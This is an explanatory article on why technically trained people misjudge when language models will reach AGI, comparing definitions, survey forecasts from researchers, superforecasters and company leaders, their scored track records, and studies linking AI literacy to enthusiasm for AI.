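# Why technically trained people overestimate how soon language models will become AGI

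## What AGI means and what counts as overestimating it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. An overestimate is a forecast of more capability, or of an earlier date, than what happened, and an underestimate is the reverse. Engineers, computer scientists and the heads of AI companies have often given dates for AGI, or for large effects from AI, that turned out too early. They have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts and found that AI experts had expected too little and company leaders slightly too much. Whether a forecast counts as an overestimate depends on exactly what it predicted.

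### From predicting text to using tools

Most current AGI forecasts concern large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment, usually a word or part of a word. During training on an enormous collection of writing, a program compares the model's probabilities with the fragment that came next in each passage, then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that fragment more probable. To produce text, software picks a probable fragment, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

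The result is a model that continues text, and it may well respond to a question with five more questions. So developers train it further on examples of helpful answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Later they add mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the model for getting them right. After this last kind of training, models tend to write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

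An agent is a model with more software around it. When the model writes a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run a program, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the best systems could complete only seconds-long tasks in 2023 and now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes agents doing more ordinary work, such as answering email, editing documents and making sales calls, though they still make errors.

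### Two definitions

A series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016 uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks that inherently call for a human, such as sitting on a jury.

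The second definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments). It appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's eighth wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

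Suppose a system does desk work better than nine in ten auditors, but costs four times an auditor's pay and cannot wire a house. If it did equally well in every other office occupation, it would be AGI by the LEAP definition. It would still not be HLMI, because it costs more than an auditor and cannot do an electrician's work.

The median LEAP expert said 2050 in spring 2026, while the AI researchers had said 2047 for HLMI in 2023, even though LEAP's definition is less demanding. Different people answered, in a different format, and those differences can evidently affect the date more than the definition does.

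The definition's effect on estimates of when AGI will arrive is easier to see when the definition is loose. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Of those polled, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community estimate in early 2026 was about 2033. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, notes that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions.

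Even careful writers sometimes mix definitions. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues use an older survey's weaker definition of HLMI, machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person, but give the dates that Grace and colleagues collected for "every task". Others give no definition. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted in September 2026 that the company's Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, as Insider.gr reported from a Bloomberg article. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and he counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can grade this one without first deciding what it means.

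### A test, a job, an economy

A forecast about AI can have one of three targets, which people easily confuse. The first is a capability demonstrated in a test, perhaps only inside the company that built the system. The second is useful work in ordinary jobs, where people rely on the system daily. The third is an effect on the economy large enough to appear in productivity or employment figures.

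Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, and observe that computer scientists usually forecast the capability while economists forecast the economic change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing, for example, did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for software, which spreads over the internet almost at once. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

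Suppose an engineer predicted in 2023 that AI would pass a hard professional exam in 2028, and that the profession would shrink by half by 2026. AI then passed the exam in 2024, but by 2026 the profession had not shrunk. The engineer underestimated AI's progress on the exam and overestimated its effect on the size of the profession, so neither "too enthusiastic" nor "too cautious" describes both predictions.

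Progress on the second target also depends heavily on the workplace. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. An AI company is one of the easiest places to put AI systems to work, because the work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and the staff know the tools very well. AI's share of the work at a hospital or a building firm could be much lower in the same month.

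### What different groups expect

The table gives the year by which each group thinks its target has a 50% chance of being met. The targets differ, so the dates can't be compared directly.

| Group | When asked | Respondents | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | 2,778 in all, 1,714 on this question | HLMI | 2047 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 1,580 in all | HLMI | 2042 |
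| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | AI able to automate over 90% of job roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | at least 264 together with superforecasters | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | counted above | LEAP's AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI company leaders | statements up to early 2026 | individuals | varies | roughly 2026–2030 |

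A newer round, made public only in September 2026, has superseded the 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the surveyors sent 19,874 invitations and had a 10% response rate. The sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the surveyors found names. In the 2016 round, the forecast date was 2061.

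The years in the LEAP rows apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave a year, assuming that this happens, and the median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it passes 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough because medians across a group do not multiply exactly.) Quoting "experts say 2050" without the condition makes the experts sound more confident of an early arrival than they were.

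The AI safety leaders were attending a summit on existential risk, and people who expect AGI in the distant future have less reason to work on its dangers or attend such a summit. The leaders' definition of AGI included manual jobs, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if it had left them out. The LEAP experts had to consider only non-physical work, yet their date is 17 years later. In this comparison, who was asked seems to matter more than how AGI was defined.

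Company leaders' forecasts are earlier still. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put them at one to four years away. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what these leaders were warning about.

An individual's forecast can shift by several years within a single year. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a November update from his group, the AI Futures Project, whose title places the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research, so the two dates refer to different events.

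Expecting AGI is also different from expecting it to come from today's methods. By March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had answers from 475 AI researchers on this point. According to Voss, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current AI approaches (building larger models with more data and computing power) would achieve AGI. These answers concern a method and give no date, so a researcher could choose "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI in ten years.

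Some researchers seem to believe both that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it already exists or will come within five years. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% gave the first answer and 66% gave the second. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both.

### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks (1,714 answers) and 2116 for all occupations (774 answers).

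Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the 69-year gap, and nobody else has explained it. They mention two differences in how the questions were set up. The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a particular surgeon may make automation seem further off than the phrase "every task" does. The other difference is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap remained in the December 2024 round, when the forecasts were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for occupations.

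A smaller change in the question's format also moved the date. The forecast probability of HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, but after 34 years among those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

In LEAP's first wave, in 2025, panelists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, with "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress in AI, and predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about shares of the panel.

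Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate forecast to take 55% of the vote could have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through a related case, the probability that the panel as a whole picks "rapid". In the example, a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The panelist's probability of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

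Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes. Respondents who expected much less had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have shifted answers towards faster progress. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP paper, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

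In December 2025 the institute corrected the text and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that a vote in 2030 would give it a result to score forecasts against, and titotal accepted that one question out of 18 does not invalidate the study. The AGI question in the eighth wave also depends on the panel's future opinion, but panelists answer it directly with a probability and a year, which avoids this confusion.

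### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For N questions, with p the stated probability and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Say a forecaster gives 90% to one event and 60% to another, and only the first happens. The penalties are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and their average is 0.185. The forecaster did better than someone who answers 50% to everything, who would get 0.25.

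However, the score doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. A forecast of 20% for something that happens scores 0.64, and so does a forecast of 80% for something that doesn't. To find out whether people overestimate AI, one has to look at the direction of their errors.

Some forecasts about AI can easily be checked against measurements. LEAP panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, with length defined as the time the task takes a human. The research group METR measures this, so anyone can compare the forecasts with its results in January 2027.

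AGI forecasts dated after 2026, including every survey date in the table, cannot be scored yet. The earliest dates predicted by company leaders are only now arriving, and the argument over those will probably be about definitions. A good record on short-term questions also doesn't settle whose AGI date to trust. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same on questions about 2025.

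## How specialists' forecasts of AI have turned out

Besides predicting when AGI will arrive, specialists have made many narrower forecasts about AI whose deadlines have passed. Since about 2021, AI researchers and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics, while heads of AI companies have often predicted AGI or the automation of programming too early.

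### The same 32 tasks in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace, who started the surveys of AI researchers, asked 352 of them when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay, and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. In one version of the question, researchers gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

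Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the researchers gave them. Levermore counted ten tasks that AI had achieved, with a plausible range of 7 to 15, while the researchers' probabilities added up to about nine. The Brier score was 0.21. To look for a bias, Levermore multiplied every forecast time by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.27. Dividing the original times by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. If the researchers had consistently expected AI much too early or much too late, one of these changes should have improved the score.

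A score of 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving each of the 32 tasks a 31% chance, knowing only that 10 of them would happen. Nobody could have known that total in advance, though, and Levermore put the researchers at a slight disadvantage by rounding their probabilities down. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about which tasks would come first, but they were better at judging the overall pace.

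Text generation and coding advanced faster than researchers expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of writing simple Python programs within ten years, but it took about five. They were 90% sure that AI would win at Angry Birds within six years, but it had not. Their forecasts were right in total partly because these errors cancelled out.

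Grace repeated the questions word for word in summer 2022, and this time the researchers expected progress to be far slower than it was. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the two rounds and found nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than the 2022 median forecast, and none that it achieved later. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five of the nine, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. AI had already achieved other tasks on the list before the survey. The poker program Pluribus beat champion players in 2019, yet the median researcher in 2022 expected that achievement in 2027.

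Alexander's explanation is that most respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, rather than working out a date: a few years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one, and about fifty for a hard one. Asked again six years later, they give much the same number. The typical forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between what we would see if respondents had repeated the same date and if they had repeated the same number of years. If this explanation is correct, the researchers of 2016 were partly lucky, because progress happened to take about as many years as respondents customarily give. Only 45 of some 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the habit would have to be common in the field.

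These gradings involve judgement. In February 2023, Alexander counted the high school essay as done, but Levermore did not. A researcher with a stricter standard than the judges for answering questions "better than an expert" would also have had good reason to give a later date.

### Experts and superforecasters in the same tournament

Other forecasters also underestimated progress in these years. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began a series of forecasting contests on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. Scores rose above nearly the whole range that the forecasters had thought likely. Sarma and colleagues report that in the second year machine learning researchers came closer, while superforecasters still expected too little progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)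 also reports that forecasts were too low, but it says experts were further off than professional forecasters, so the contests don't settle which group to trust.

A larger comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The scores are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

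One question was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so their Brier scores on the question are:

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

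The olympiad result alone can't prove that 2.3% was a bad estimate, since about one in 43 events with that probability happens. But the experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages. Across these three benchmarks and the olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. All four results depended heavily on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

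The same people expected too much from climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress can evidently be mistaken for insight in a field where it makes forecasts more accurate.

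Individual forecasters of either kind failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the recent trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare disasters that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

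Participants in the tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

At the end of 2024 AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited people to forecast the year ahead. Of the 421 who took part, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years of it or less. They came mainly through social media and the site's newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. A tendency to overestimate AI should be easy to find in this group. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025:

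| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
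| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Much of the accuracy on FrontierMath came from when people answered. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters had answered after the announcement, so most had seen the jump before making their forecast.

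On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a high score suggests that a model could help with cyberattacks. They were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do. People with very early AGI dates often expected too much progress instead. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, both of the AI Futures Project, did worst on RE-Bench, where they expected more progress than occurred. Kokotajlo still finished 41st overall, and Larsen finished 16th.

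The errors were larger outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast also implied too little growth. It implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the true starting figure, but revenue grew nearly fivefold.

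The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure rose only from about 0.4% to 0.625%. Some who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push it up quickly. Economists often accuse technologists of overrating the importance of their own technology, and Epoch AI's writer compares the forecasters' error to this.

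LEAP's experts are a more senior and more varied group, but their forecast for one benchmark was further off. In late 2025 their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was enough to reach the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early.

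The panel's next short-term forecast was little better. In spring 2026 its experts forecast the time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the institute found that a new model's time horizon was already close to their median forecast.

### Mathematics

The largest errors so far are in mathematics. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal in 2066. The median fell to 2037 in the 2022 survey, then rose to about 2045 in 2023. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2023 respondents also expected AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in 27 years, or about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium problems, six of which were unsolved at the time.

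Todd reports that by December 2024 the median date for AI solving a famous mathematical problem was about 2054, twelve years later than the same survey's date for HLMI. Taken literally, researchers expected machines to outdo human workers at every task well before solving that problem. The gap is another sign that many respondents answer each question separately, as Alexander suspected, though one could object that the two dates are compatible because no human worker had solved the problem either.

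LEAP asked its panel about the same thing in August and September 2025, but with an easier condition. AI only had to solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's probabilities as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The estimates for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving 30% or less and another quarter giving 81% or more.

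The forecast came true within a year, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute hardly affects the forecast, which required only that AI give substantial assistance.

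On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

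These were among many such results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

LEAP's 60% forecast for 2040 was fairly good. The event happened, so that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better, and the 10% forecast for 2027 gets 0.81. However, some panelists gave a low number because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. If LEAP waits for an award before it counts a solution, no proof from 2026 can count by 2027, and those panelists will have been right for a reason that has little to do with AI's ability.

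Most of the doubters' reasons concerned ability. They said that olympiad problems take a gifted student an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem needs new concepts that language models can't produce. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and gave a 7% chance for December 2027, made a similar mistake. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and producing new ideas. FrontierMath scores also rose much faster than Todd expected, reaching 94% by September 2026.

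Most of the people who expected a Millennium problem to be solved soon were from the industry. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". The solution took 20 months and came from OpenAI. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics that July, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

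On Metaculus, 17 forecasters answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which required AI to solve the problem independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median forecast was December 2035. The question will stay open until a journal publishes such a proof and someone decides how much human guidance "independently" allows.

Mathematics may be a special case. Panelists with high forecasts stressed that a computer can verify a proof, which gives developers a clear signal for training models. Most jobs have no equally reliable way to check the work.

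### Deadlines from company leaders

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has repeatedly predicted when AGI will arrive. According to Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous tracking site, he said in December 2023 that AGI would come by 2025, said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and moved his AGI prediction to 2026 in November 2024. *2025 in AI predictions* records that during 2025 he said digital superintelligence might arrive that year and added, "If it doesn’t happen this year, next year for sure."

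"Smarter than any single human" is vague, but on any broad reading it was false at the end of 2025, when the best AI system failed more than a quarter of the simple computer tasks in OSWorld. The claim came true in mathematics about a year late, when AI proved results that no human had managed, but it is still unfulfilled for intelligence in general. As time passes, Musk keeps predicting nearly the same wait, as the researchers did. The researchers usually said five to ten years, and Musk says one or two.

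In November 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI also mentioned 2025 as a possible date for AGI. The tracking site marks this as wrong, but notes that he said "could be". If something that "could" happen doesn't, the forecast was bad only if the speaker meant a high probability, and listeners can't tell that from the wording.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast, which was due by September 2025, as missed. Major companies later estimated the share at around 25–30%, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), though they measure it in different ways.

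Whether Amodei was wrong or only late depends on whose code one counts, which his prediction did not specify. At Anthropic, the AI-written share was over 80% in May 2026, and in September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions. The September figure is from a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). If the two figures measure the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between eight and twelve months after the deadline. The prediction was therefore late for Anthropic, but for programmers as a whole it was wrong in September 2025, and Anthropic's figures can't show whether it has come true since. Mark Zuckerberg avoided this ambiguity in 2025 by predicting only that AI would write most of the code for certain projects at Meta within 12 to 18 months.

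Even if Amodei's date had been right, somebody who took "90% of code" to mean that companies would need only a tenth as many engineers would have overestimated the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI removes nine-tenths of that, the same work, including planning and reviewing, takes 64% of the original time. The engineer then gets about 1.6 times as much done.

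Other deadlines are still ahead. In early 2025 Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Altman expected that AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Both statements are in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

Todd suggests that when company leaders forecast six months, people should expect six to 18. Amodei forecast three to six months for something that took 14 to 18 at Anthropic, which just about fits. But nobody has scored all of the leaders' statements, so the rule is based on only some of them.

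### How the choice of questions shapes the result

| Target | Who forecast it, and when | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks feasible by early 2023, out of 32 | AI researchers, 2016 | About 9 | 10 | Almost none |
| Five tasks that ChatGPT achieved | AI researchers, summer 2022 | 4–10 years | About 3 months | Underestimate |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Experts; superforecasters, 2022 | 8.6%; 2.3% | July 2025 | Underestimate |
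| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024 | Experts; superforecasters, 2022 | $3.50; $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Overestimate of progress |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024 | Experts; superforecasters, 2022 | 0.60; 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Overestimate |
| Five AI benchmarks, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters | See above | See above | Small, in both directions; Cybench well under |
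| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | AI Digest forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Underestimate |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, 2025 | AI Digest forecasters | 2% | 0.625% | Overestimate |
| Hard programming benchmark, 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Underestimate |
| Millennium problem solved with AI's help | LEAP experts, 2025 | 10% by 2027 | September 2026 | Underestimate |
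| AI smarter than any single human | Musk, April 2024 | End of 2025 | Not by then | Overestimate |
| AI writes 90% of code | Amodei, March 2025 | By September 2025 | At Anthropic, by September 2026 | Overestimate |

Panels of specialists guessed too low on most of the AI tests, and individual company leaders were too early with the two broad claims. Specialists don't always overestimate AI's effect on the world, though, because they also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers. Even forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 set it far too low. In 2026, superforecasters were again too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and Todd notes that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

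The results in such a table depend heavily on which questions were asked. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI on Metaculus, and it later analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The same forecasters could therefore have looked too cautious or too enthusiastic, depending on which of these questions a tournament included. Some of the non-benchmark questions also had little to do with AI progress, such as several about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

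Benchmarks also skew forecasting errors toward underestimates. The best score so far can rise but never fall, so a forecast of little change can be much too low but not much too high. Researchers tend to build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, which leaves scores a lot of room to rise above the forecast.

Collections of failed predictions, by contrast, consist mostly of predictions that were too optimistic. Keenable's list has 44 predictions by 30 people that missed their deadlines, and only two were too pessimistic. Six were by Musk, several of them about driverless cars. But the list includes only claims whose deadlines have passed, and someone who says that AGI is decades away, or will never come, has no deadline to miss for a long time. The list therefore shows that early deadlines often fail, but not how often specialists as a whole expect too much.

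Selection of this kind doesn't explain everything. Grace asked about the same 32 tasks in the same wording in 2016 and 2022. The forecasts were roughly right in 2016, but the 2022 forecasts gave dates that were far too late. The difference between the two years was the pace of progress in language models.

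## Whether technical education protects against enthusiasm

The AI researchers who expected too little of language models in 2022 understood the technology far better than most people do, and so did many of the company leaders who promised AGI too early. Technical knowledge did not prevent these errors, but it might make people less eager to use AI, better at judging the work they do with it, or more accurate in their forecasts. Researchers have studied these effects separately, with quite different results.

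### Knowledge and the wish to use AI

People usually assume that someone who understands AI will want to use it more. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) polled four groups, and 64% to 74% of each group shared this assumption. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

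One set of studies found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The studies measured AI literacy, meaning factual knowledge of AI, with multiple-choice tests of 17 or 25 questions rather than self-ratings. In a sample of 1,006 people that resembled the American population, those with lower scores were more willing to have AI rather than a human do things like invent a recipe or suggest what to do on a date. Each extra correct answer went with a preference for AI about 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale. Students with lower scores were also more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. Across 27 countries, people viewed AI products more favourably where there was less AI expertise.

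Tully and colleagues' proposed explanation is that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. A program that can predict which jokes people will find funny may look as if it has a sense of humour. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in earlier examples will probably be less impressed. Participants with lower scores agreed more strongly that AI seems like wizardry and reported more awe.

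If this explanation is right, the difference should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human feelings. In a study of 1,006 consumers, it reversed for those tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for tasks like writing an opinionated editorial, but less keen than people who knew more for tasks like checking a news outlet's sources.

The sense of magic may explain only a small part of the link between knowledge and preference. In the American sample, it accounted statistically for between 10% and 30% of that link. The researchers also measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything, so it is unclear whether a course on AI would reduce a person's enthusiasm.

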